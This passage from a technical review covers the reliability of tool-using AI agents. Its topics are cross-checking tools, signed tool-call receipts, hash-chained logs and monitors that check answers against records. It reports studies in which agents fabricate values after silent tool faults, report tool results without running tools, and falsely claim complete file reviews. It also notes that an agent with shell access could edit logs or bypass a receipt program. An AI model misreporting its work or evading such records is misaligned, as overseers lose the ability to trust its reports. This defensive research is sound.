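| Faulty read_metrics | 28.57% | 29.02% | 53.33% | 0% |

RIVA with K = 2 also used fewer steps and tokens than ReAct in their longest runs. It never took more than 17 steps, whereas 33% of ReAct runs reached the 45-step limit even with correct tools. RIVA used at most 38,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task with correct tools and 50,000 with a faulty one, compared with 78,000 and 90,000 for ReAct.

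### What the results show about cross-checking

More than two thirds of RIVA's lead over ReAct with faulty tools has nothing to do with recovering from tool faults. With the results for the two faults combined, ReAct scored 27.3% and RIVA scored 50.0%, a lead of about 22.7 points. RIVA was already 15.8 points ahead when every tool worked. Abuzakuk and colleagues summarise the test as a recovery from 27.3% to 50.0%, but the faults had lowered ReAct's score by less than one percentage point, from 28.0%.

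The results by task type help explain why ReAct's total barely changed:

| System and task | Correct tools | Faulty get_logs | Faulty read_metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, detection | 50.0% | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| ReAct, localization | 22.2% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| ReAct, analysis | 12.5% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| RIVA (K = 2), detection | 66.7% | 100% | 80.0% |
| RIVA (K = 2), localization | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
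| RIVA (K = 2), analysis | 20.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% |

To show the harm that faulty tools cause, the paper opens with ReAct's localization score falling from 22.2% to 11.1% and its detection score from 50% to 40%. These figures match the results for faulty read_metrics. With the same fault, ReAct's analysis score rose from 12.5% to 33.3%, which more than made up for the losses.

RIVA's total was higher with either faulty tool than with correct ones. Successful cross-checking can't easily explain this, because it can limit the damage from a broken tool but shouldn't make a broken tool better than a working one. ReAct's detection score rose similarly, and Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent turns straight to the metrics, which are shorter and easier to interpret, when get_logs returns nothing. The same may be true of RIVA, since both systems gained most in the same places: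 detection without logs and analysis without metrics. If so, the test partly measures the benefit of giving the model less to read.

Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's improvement with correct tools to the division of work between two agents, which they say keeps failed tool calls from crowding out the verifier's goal. But RIVA with K = 1 has the same two agents and scored 27.67%, slightly below ReAct. The improvement appeared only when the verifier had to wait for a second result. Perhaps the second result helped the verifier notice its own mistakes, such as misreading a log, even when both tools worked. Or two agents may help only when there are several results to compare. Testing a single agent that had to use two tools per property would help separate these explanations, but the test did not include one.

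RIVA did clearly worse only on localization, where it fell from 40% to 20% with either faulty tool. Abuzakuk and colleagues trace this to the tool generation agent. When it has the wrong name for a service, it makes exploratory calls to find the right one but doesn't add them to the history. It may then have to repeat the search for the next call, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. The researchers suggest recording these calls too.

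All of these differences may rest on very few runs. The smallest counts that reproduce both the totals and the results by task type are:

| System | Correct tools | Faulty get_logs | Faulty read_metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7 of 25 | 7 of 27 | 8 of 28 |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 7 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

On these counts, localization's fall from 40% to 20% means one success in five instead of two. One more success with correct tools would have raised RIVA's total with those tools to 50%, equal to its combined score with faulty tools. The true number of runs may be larger, since running only four tasks five times each would make 20. The K = 1 percentages also could not come from fewer than 125 runs each, so the columns of the main table may use different sample sizes or averaging methods.

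Under faults, RIVA gained about 6 points and ReAct lost about 1. This 7-point difference in RIVA's favour is the figure most directly relevant to recovery, but its 95% interval runs from about −30 to +44 points, if the small counts are right and the runs were independent. The test therefore can't show whether RIVA copes better with faulty tools or is simply better at the tasks.

The comparison agent in the RIVA test was also weak. Conference slides for *AIOpsLab* (2025) report 55.93% accuracy for a ReAct agent, which is about twice the comparison agent's score and higher than RIVA's own total in any condition. The setups differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but RIVA might have shown a smaller gain over a stronger baseline.

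An empty string is also an easy silent error to handle, because it contains no false statement for the agent to believe. It can't outvote or contradict a correct result unless the agent reads it as evidence. Plausible errors would be a harder test for RIVA's model. When Yang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b plausible wrong results, it adopted 77.2% of them in search and 58.0% in code. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe empty strings as a starting point and propose testing with stale metrics and log entries attributed to the wrong source.

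### Choosing K

A simple calculation shows what each additional route can contribute. Suppose that a property is either true or false, that each route gives the wrong answer with probability p, and that the routes fail independently. With K = 2, both routes are wrong with probability p², and they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With K = 3, a majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. If p is 10%, the results are:

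| K | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |

The second route removes most of the wrong conclusions but leaves 18% of properties unresolved. The third route settles those disagreements, sometimes wrongly, because two wrong results can outvote a correct one. These figures are too optimistic if the routes share a source or code, as a later section explains, and too pessimistic for a property such as an exact count, since two independent errors will rarely produce the same wrong number.

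If a wrong conclusion is much worse than an unresolved one, K = 2 is the better choice. Otherwise, it is sensible to start with two routes and use a third only if they disagree. This gives the same majority verdict as using three routes from the start, because a third result can't change the outcome once two agree. In the example, it takes an average of 2.18 calls per property instead of 3.

RIVA with K = 3 scored 0% because it requires a third tool even when the first two agree. According to Abuzakuk and colleagues, AIOpsLab offered too few ways to check the same property with three different tools. The verifier kept waiting for a third result while the tool generation agent kept trying to produce it, and 77% of runs reached the 45-step limit. Most of these runs used few tokens because the invalid calls returned only short error messages. Starting with two tools would probably have avoided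 most of these failures.

The shortage of routes may also depend on how RIVA counts them. Chen, Shetty and colleagues list AIOpsLab's standard functions, which retrieve logs, metrics and traces (records of how requests move between services) and run shell commands that pass a security filter. A shell can run many programs, so it might provide several routes to the same fact, but under RIVA's rule it would count as one tool. The filter may also have blocked the useful commands, or the agent may not have tried them. Abuzakuk and colleagues themselves call AIOpsLab too restrictive and want a benchmark that gives the agent direct access to the system.

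### When there is no second route

Designers should tell an agent about any second routes they know of, so that it doesn't wrongly conclude that none exists. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested software that warns an agent when a result breaks an expected pattern. The warning improved performance only when it listed other tools the agent could use. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave a small model a summary of fallback tools, recovery rules and past recovery rates. In a simulated shop with alternative tools, its success rate when tools failed rose from 31.9% to 43.6%. Most of the failure types in that test were obvious, so the gain may be smaller for silent errors.

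The search for another tool also needs a limit. In RIVA, the software could stop the search after two or three failed attempts and record the outcome as "no comparison". The verifier could then continue with the rest of the specification instead of using all its steps on one property.

Abuzakuk and colleagues propose that RIVA continue with reduced confidence when it can't find K different tools. They also suggest setting K separately for each property, higher where more tools are available. They have not tested either idea, and they don't say how to calculate the reduced confidence. A percentage from the model would be hard to interpret. A simpler option would be to record how many routes returned a usable result and why there was no other, for example "one route; direct log access denied". Any later conclusion that depends on the result should include the same note, or the record of the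 uncertainty will be lost after a few steps.

Software around the model should keep track of this status, because agents respond only weakly to reliability labels in tool results. When only one system stores a value, a condition known from elsewhere may still rule out some errors. For example, an inventory count can't be negative. A value that passes such a test still comes from only one route.

Sometimes the agent should stop and report that it can't establish the property. Benchmarks differ in whether they reward this. Zhu and colleagues count a clean stop as a success when a tool has failed permanently and no alternative exists. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used such cases in training but left them out of their main evaluation, because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping correctly.

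## Keeping a record of tool calls

A record of tool calls is needed because a cross-check may compare results that an agent collected many steps apart, and because a mistake may be discovered only after the task is over.

### What to record

Each field in the record supports a later check:

| Field | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Call | An identifier, the task and step, the tool and its arguments | Finding the call behind a claim, and seeing whether it asked the right question |
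| Result | The raw output or a hash of it | Comparing the agent's answer with what the tool returned |
| Time | When the tool answered, and the date of its data | Rejecting stale results and lining up two readings |
| Source and lineage | Where the data came from and each processing step since | Finding out whether two results share a source |
| Completeness | How much the tool returned out of how much exists | Testing counts and totals |
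| Version | The version of the tool and the service behind it | Linking a rise in errors to an update |
| Errors and retries | Failed attempts and their causes | Seeing whether a result is stable |
| Use | The claim or decision that relied on the result | Finding what to correct if the result was wrong |

The record needs to include both the arguments the model wrote and those the tool received. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, altered one argument of an agent's first call after the model had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. Compared with unaltered runs of the same tasks, 286 answers went from right to wrong. In 157 of these cases, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The model had written the call correctly in 152 of those 157, so a log of only what the model wrote would have shown no error in them. Ordinary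 wrappers can also change a call, for instance by adding a default page size.

A hash is a short code that software computes from data. If one character of the data changes, so does the hash, so it's a good way to check whether a stored copy is intact. But nobody can turn a hash back into the data, so it's better to keep the raw result unless it is very large or sensitive. Hashing also gives only limited privacy, because anyone who can guess a value can hash the guess and compare, as xkumakichi (2026) points out in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, a draft internet standard.

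A single "success" field is too coarse for a record of tool calls. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values from simulated company systems, which it queried through tools that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. No answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but between 3.5% and 45.3% were, depending on the fault, when the tool returned "ok" with a redacted, corrupted or otherwise unusable value.

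The record should keep the status a tool reports separate from whether the result contains what the agent asked for. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) uses three states: success, partial (the format is valid but data is missing) and failed. If the service doesn't report how much data exists, the record should list completeness as "unknown".

Having the model fill in a status field may help too. When Sethi and colleagues made the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. But many of the faults in this test were visible in the result, and a model would probably mark a plausible wrong number as "OK".

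### An example record

Suppose a shop's agent has to decide whether to accept an order for 40 desk lamps. Its record of a stock check might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Call | Call 417, order 2291, step 3: stock_lookup |
| Arguments from the model | product = LAMP-20 |
| Arguments the tool received | product = LAMP-20, max_sites = 3 |
| Result | Leeds 31, York 22, Hull 9 |
| Hash of the result | 7c1e… (64 characters in full) |
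| Time observed | 5 June 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Date of the data | 5 June 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Lineage | Stock database → 09:00 copy → stock service → stock_lookup |
| Completeness | Partial: 3 of 4 sites |
| Version | stock_lookup 2.3 |
| Errors and retries | First attempt timed out, second succeeded |
| Use | "At least 40 lamps are in stock" (step 4) |

The three sites hold 62 lamps between them, so the missing site doesn't affect this claim, though it would affect the claim "the shop has 62 lamps". The age of the data is a bigger problem, because the figures were five hours old and the claim would be false if the shop had sold 23 lamps since 09:00.

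If an engineer later discovers that the 09:00 copy was corrupt, they can use the lineage field to find every result that came from it, and the last field to find the decisions that relied on those results.

### Who writes the record

The software that runs the tools should fill in every field of the record that it can observe, because a model's own account may include calls that never ran. Gurram tested 13 models with simulated tools and found that they reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

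Most of these cases involved a flaw in the harness. A model was supposed to write a tool call and wait for the result, but sometimes it wrote the call and a final answer together. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. This explained 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model ran no tool. A log compiled from the model's text would have listed all 462 unexecuted calls.

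The rates therefore describe the models in this harness. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs there and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. A harness can prevent the problem by cutting off the model's output after the call and running the tool before accepting an answer.

Newer models also misreport their work when running in their developers' own software. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files and describe how they had done it. The researchers used the tool calls as the record of what each agent had read, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

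In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. Its final report falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs and did not mention the unread files in another 213, so 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe a research assistant in which the application writes the log by watching the agent's actions. The agent has no tool for writing to it. The log labels each link between an action and a file:

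- "Observed" means that the tool named the file, or that a comparison of the folder before and after a command showed the change.
- "Inferred" means that a neighbouring step could have caused the change.
- "Declared" means that only the model asserts the link.

The "use" field in the lamp record would usually be "declared", because the harness can't observe which result a model relied on. The application also hashes files, so it can mark a citation as stale if the file has changed since the agent cited it.

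Sub-agents are harder to cover. K-Dense BYOK reconstructs their actions afterwards from their own records instead of monitoring them as they work. It may hash a file some time after the sub-agent wrote it, and would then miss any change made in between.

### How receipts work

An agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to edit a log stored there. A receipt makes such edits detectable by adding a signature that the model can't produce. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, built a system called NabaOS that works as follows:

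1. The model asks for a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness hashes the input and the raw output.
3. It creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes, the time, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as the sender of an email.
4. It signs the receipt with a secret key and stores it.
5. It gives the model the raw output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
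6. The model writes its answer and tags each factual claim with a type and the receipt that supports it.
7. Ordinary software checks each claim against the receipt.

The signature is

s = HMAC(id | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, key)

where HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with a hash. To check a receipt, the software recomputes s and compares it with the stored value. A model without the key can't make a valid receipt for a call that never ran.

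The software matches each type of claim to receipts differently. Basu adapted the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies knowledge by its source. For a claim taken directly from a tool, such as "Alice sent three emails", the software compares the number and the sender with the receipt. For an inference, such as "Alice seems worried", it checks only that the emails behind the inference exist. For a claim of absence, such as "no emails found", the receipt must show zero results. If the answer cites a web page, a receipt must show that the agent fetched it. The software flags claims with no supporting receipt.

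The signature formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu describes the count as protected. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5 and leave the signature valid. A designer can fix this by signing every field, or by keeping the raw output and recounting the results, since the signature covers the output's hash.

HMAC also uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. Most of the later designs use public-key signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with a separate public key that can't sign.

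### How well receipts caught false claims

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted false claim, with 200 of each type:

| Planted claim | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
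| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common, so the rates in the table imply about 87%. Basu also reports false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and about 12 milliseconds of extra time per response. The best of the other methods, a classifier trained on features of the response, detected 68% and raised false alarms on 10%. It is unclear why Basu's system missed 5.8% of the calls that never ran, since looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail.

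False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in real use, where false claims should be rarer than in this test. If 5% of 1,000 responses contained a false claim, NabaOS would catch about 45 of those 50 and wrongly flag 38 of the 950 correct responses.

The check for inferences depends on the model tagging its claims correctly. Models supplied the tags in about 85% to 92% of responses, and NabaOS treated the rest as unsupported. A model that tagged every claim as tool output could get some inferences past the check, but it couldn't forge a receipt.

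### Tying a claim to the exact text

A valid receipt can end up attached to the wrong claim. An answer about lamps might cite a genuine receipt for desks, or for last week's stock. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, guard against this by computing one hash over four things:

- the claim and its exact position in the agent's answer;
- the exact passage in the source, with its start and end points;
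- the version of the source;
- the ordered list of events that led to the answer.

If someone swaps any of the four parts, the hash no longer matches. In 1,280 tests with swapped parts, the software caught 1,275. Simpler systems most often missed swaps that moved a claim from one record to another. A citation and a separate log caught 18.0% of these, and adding a shared run number raised that to 22.7%. The combined hash caught 99.2%.

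The hash shows that the claim and the passage belong together, but not that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues test support separately. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage, so the passage "York has no lamps" would support the claim "York has 40 lamps". In another test, the software rejected all 144 records with structural tampering but accepted all 16 claims designed to fool the word rule.

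The design also assumes that the recording software is trustworthy and working. If it logs the wrong output, the hash will still match the record, so checking the hash won't reveal the error.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Signing each receipt doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted one. A hash chain addresses this by storing in each entry the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

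Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone edits or removes entry 2, the hash stored in entry 3 no longer matches. But a person with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash, or cut off the last few entries without breaking a link, so someone else needs to keep a copy of the latest hash.

A Merkle tree makes it possible to confirm that a log contains a record without reading the whole log. With four records, the software hashes each one and then combines the hashes in pairs:

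a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂),  b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄),  root = H(a ‖ b)

The log's keeper can prove that record 3 is in the log by supplying h₄ and a. The checker hashes record 3, combines the hash with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the published root. For a log of a million records, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses both structures. A separate program sits between the agent and its tools, holds the signing key and records every call that passes through it. Each receipt shows whether the call was executed and whether it succeeded, which distinguishes a call that the tool rejected from one that ran and failed. In tests, the software detected all 200 altered receipts and correctly classified all 40 calls, 30 of which had deliberate faults. An agent that can also run shell commands directly can bypass the program and act without leaving a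 receipt.

An agent's owner may not trust the company that runs it, and that company usually controls the harness and its keys. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives the call therefore signs a receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public Merkle log. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, excluding sending it to the log.

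Even this log may not show everything an agent did. If it holds 20 receipts for an agent and the log's operator returns only 10, those 10 will still pass every check. To guard against this, the owner can download the whole log, or have services send receipts to several logs and query them all. Neither step helps if the agent did its work without calling a participating service. As of May 2026, Figuera reported that no services had adopted the system.

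A log written by the harness, with the key held in a separate program, is probably enough for a team that runs its own agents and worries mainly about faulty tools and false reports. Public logs make more sense when the people who run the agent have a reason to alter its log.

### What a receipt cannot prove

A receipt proves that a tool returned a result, but not that the result was true. If the 09:00 copy of the stock database were wrong, the shop might accept an order it couldn't fill even though the lamp record had valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. Maxwell acknowledges that a faulty or dishonest tool server produces a validly signed false receipt. Figuera's design has the same problem, since the service that signs the receipt also supplies the data that may be wrong.

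In xkumakichi's format, both the agent and the party that delegated the task can sign a receipt. According to the draft, two valid signatures tie both parties to the same record but don't establish that the record is correct.

In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims that NabaOS marked "fully verified" were correct, and most of the incorrect ones came from tools that had returned wrong data. The figure would be lower with tools less reliable than the simulated ones in the test.

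### Spotting a tool that is drifting

A record of many calls may show that a tool has started to behave differently, which a record of one call can't. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, list several causes of such drift, including API updates, changes in the software a tool depends on and failures in the systems behind it. Their toolbox, OpenTools, records each tool's version and test results. When maintainers accept a user's failure report, it becomes a test they can rerun.

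Records from ordinary use can add to these tests. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* proposes measuring the share of calls that return partial data. A rising share may reveal a failing tool while the agent's answers are still mostly right. This measure needs no second tool, but it can't detect results that are complete but wrong.

Cross-checks can reveal some of those. RIVA's history groups results by the property being checked, and grouping results by tool instead shows how often each tool disagrees with others. Suppose the shop regularly compares stock_lookup with shelf_count, a tool that reads sensors on the shelves:

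| Week | Version of stock_lookup | Comparisons | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 50 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 50 | 11 |

The tools disagreed in 6 of the first 150 comparisons, or 4%. At that rate, week 4 should have produced about 2 disagreements. The chance of 11 or more would be less than 1 in 100,000 if the comparisons were independent, so something has probably changed.

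The new version of stock_lookup is an obvious suspect, but a fault in shelf_count would produce the same numbers. If the shop treated shelf_count as the standard, it would record 11 errors against stock_lookup and might stop using a tool that works. A third tool, order_ledger, which calculates stock from deliveries and sales, could help to tell them apart:

| Pair in week 4 | Comparisons | Disagreements |
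|---|---|---|
| stock_lookup and shelf_count | 50 | 11 |
| stock_lookup and order_ledger | 50 | 2 |
| shelf_count and order_ledger | 50 | 11 |

Now shelf_count looks like the faulty tool and the update to stock_lookup looks like a coincidence, but this conclusion could also be wrong. If stock_lookup and order_ledger both rely on the same delivery records, and someone has entered a batch of deliveries twice, those two tools will agree on the wrong number, and the sensors will have the worst score despite being right. The lineage field can warn of this, but the surest check is to have someone count the lamps in a few of the disputed cases.

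Confirmed results like these are also the best basis for estimating a tool's reliability. If staff count the stock in 50 randomly chosen cases and find stock_lookup right every time, its error rate could still be well above zero. A tool that is wrong 5.8% of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of being right in all 50 cases. The cases need to be random because checking only suspicious results will make the tool look worse than it is.

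Estimates should also be separate for each version of a tool, because 1,000 good results from version 2.3 may be weak evidence about version 2.4. Receipts in xkumakichi's format aren't enough for this by themselves, because the signed part contains the tool's name but not its version. The draft also recommends recording which callers contributed to each estimate, because if one caller supplies most of the receipts for a tool, faults in that caller's setup can distort the tool's score.

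## Checking the agent's answer against the record

With a record of tool calls, software can check an agent's answer before anyone acts on it. Value matching tests whether the figures in the answer appear in a tool result. Recomputation repeats the agent's calculation on the data the tools returned. Both can run as ordinary code and can catch made-up numbers, but neither can show that the tools returned all the data.

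### A test with real files and known answers

Kaynar and colleagues tested these checks in RetryRealistic, an environment that gives each agent real files with real permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Four of the agent's eight tools handle files and directories, and the others run commands, query databases, send web requests and do arithmetic. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven across the 30 tasks. Every task has a known answer and a second way to reach it if a tool fails.

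They also chose the call at which each fault starts. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and a retry succeeds half the time. Refused permissions and logins, missing files, failed commands, malformed output and partial data persist. With partial data, the tool reports success but leaves out rows or, in some web responses, rescales the numbers.

Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the known answer and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, such as a report that the data was unavailable. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, so it includes a total that an agent correctly added up from incomplete data.

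| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

An agent that recovers well can still be unsafe when it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

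Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 6.1% to 16.4% for the other eight faults. The rate among agents that received bad data is probably higher, because in 17 of the 324 partial-data runs the agent never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the cause silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid on arrival, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on it. They contrast this with another possible explanation, that the agent retries a broken tool until it runs short of steps and then invents something.

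The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the content that the faulty call returned and kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same.

| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The rate of honest failure hardly changed. Agents found the right answer another way more often after a denial than after partial data, which gave them less reason to look. The effect differed between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% with partial data and 33% with a denial.

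Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents retried a call that had visibly failed, using only persistent faults:

| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

These figures count against the idea that agents fabricate after too many retries. They are weaker evidence for silent ingestion, because a call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so nearly all the partial-data runs must be in the top row. Without them, that row's fabrication rate would be about 15%. When a tool refused permission or a login, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs, no matter how often they retried.

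A tool returned partial or malformed data in 609 runs, and in 554 of them the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. More repeats would not have helped, because both faults persist across repeated calls.

Written reasoning seems to help agents doubt a faulty result. When the researchers removed it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but the rate with partial data was 40%, about the same as without the instruction, probably because an agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed.

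### How the monitor checks an answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents use. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews every step and can send the agent advice up to five times per run. It also checks the final answer.

In an early version, the model only had to decide whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected answers 118 times; 39 of those answers were correct and 46 were wrong. The model couldn't verify its judgments because it had no way to establish the right answer.

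The later version uses four checks:

1. **Value matching.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. **A checkable value.** If the answer contains no such value, the agent has to restate its result, and the code checks it on the next turn.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task calls for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the retrieved rows and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
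4. **The right question.** A model decides whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one in the task. Its instructions tell it not to judge the numbers.

The checker recomputes totals before it rejects any value for not matching a tool result, because a correct total may not appear in any of the results. For example, an agent that finds 31 lamps in Leeds and 22 in York will report 53, a number that no tool returned.

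After a rejection, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its answer once. A mistaken rejection therefore does less harm, since the agent can submit a correct answer again. The value check is also lenient. A single match is enough, so an answer with one real figure and three invented ones would pass.

### Why the wrong revenue total passes

In the revenue example from the first section, the agent added up half the rows and reported $32,000 instead of $48,750. Suppose the table had six rows with these amounts, which are invented for illustration:

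| Row | Revenue | Did the tool return it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | Yes |
| 2 | $11,000 | Yes |
| 3 | $9,000 | Yes |
| 4 | $6,250 | No |
| 5 | $5,500 | No |
| 6 | $5,000 | No |

The answer states a checkable value and addresses the right question. Recomputing the sum of $12,000, $11,000 and $9,000 also gives $32,000. Value matching succeeds if the agent used the calculator tool, because 32,000 then appears in a tool result. If the agent added the numbers itself, recomputation has already confirmed the total.

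In general, let R be all the rows in the table and R′ the rows that the tool returned. The correct answer is the sum over R, but the software can only test whether

answer = sum over R′.

The missing rows affect neither side of this equation, so the check would pass even if the tool had returned one row out of a thousand. Detecting an incomplete record requires information from outside the record, such as an independent total.

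### What the monitor changed

The monitor improved the results overall but did little about partial data:

| Outcome | No monitor | Code checks only | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated, partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |
| Fabricated, other eight faults | 13.5% | 8.4% | 6.9% |

The last row, calculated from the published totals, shows that the full monitor roughly halved fabrication for the other eight faults. Partial data then accounted for nearly half of the remaining fabrications.

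With partial data, the code checks did not help, and even the full monitor's improvement there may be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the change would be about −13.5 to +1 percentage points.

One reason is that the monitor starts only after an error appears. Partial data produces no error message, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. Starting it earlier would probably not have helped much, because a total calculated from incomplete rows still passes the checks.

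The benefit also depended on the agent. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 points less often but was correct 5.7 points less often. The recomputation check misread tasks whose answer was derived from a total, such as a converted amount, and rejected some correct answers.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from checking answers. Kaynar and colleagues credit the difference between the two versions of the monitor to the check for the right question, which implies that both versions also gave advice during the run. If so, they never tested the answer checks alone, and some of the improvement may have come from giving weaker models a stronger model's suggestions for what to try next.

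### Gaps that the harness creates

Even when a tool returns complete data, the harness can lose part of it before the model sees it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux system activity. Its harness cut off long results at a fixed length, which shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. In the shortened results, one field near the end reached the model in only 4.7% of calls, while another field reached it in 99.3%.

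The researchers could measure the loss because their transcripts held both the full result and the text that the harness sent to the model. If a log holds only the shortened text, the agent's answer may match it perfectly. Sehgal and colleagues point out that checking the log cannot reveal a loss that occurred before the text was logged.

The cuts did not always lead to wrong answers. In a controlled test, the agent identified the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with cuts and 14 of 15 without. The agent could also find the process in other results, where it was prominent, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. On a larger recording where the evidence was harder to find elsewhere, the agent succeeded in none of 5 runs with cuts and 3 of 6 without.

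It is therefore best to record the tool's output before the harness shortens it and to check the answer against that version. This catches anything the harness cut, but not rows that the tool itself left out.

### When a number matches the wrong thing

Value matching can also fail when the record is complete, because the same number may appear in it for another reason. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a simple checker that searches tool results for the identifiers, quotations and numbers in an answer. It accepts an identifier that is part of a longer one, so an invented "SKU-4" would match a real result about "SKU-42". Gupta acknowledges that a match may concern a different entity.

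In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), annotators took 211 results from scientific papers written by AI agents and tried to trace each one to the agent's own files. They traced 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 had no source. For example, one paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but in the agent's files the number was a running time of 1.57 seconds.

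Testing whether a number appears anywhere in the files caught few of these errors, accepting between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

Their own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same number in the files. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words in the label and file path, the score is

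s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

Suppose the claim has four relevant words, the label has three, and they share two. Together they contain five different words, so s = 2 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.45. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with up to ten nearby wrong values and certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than all of them.

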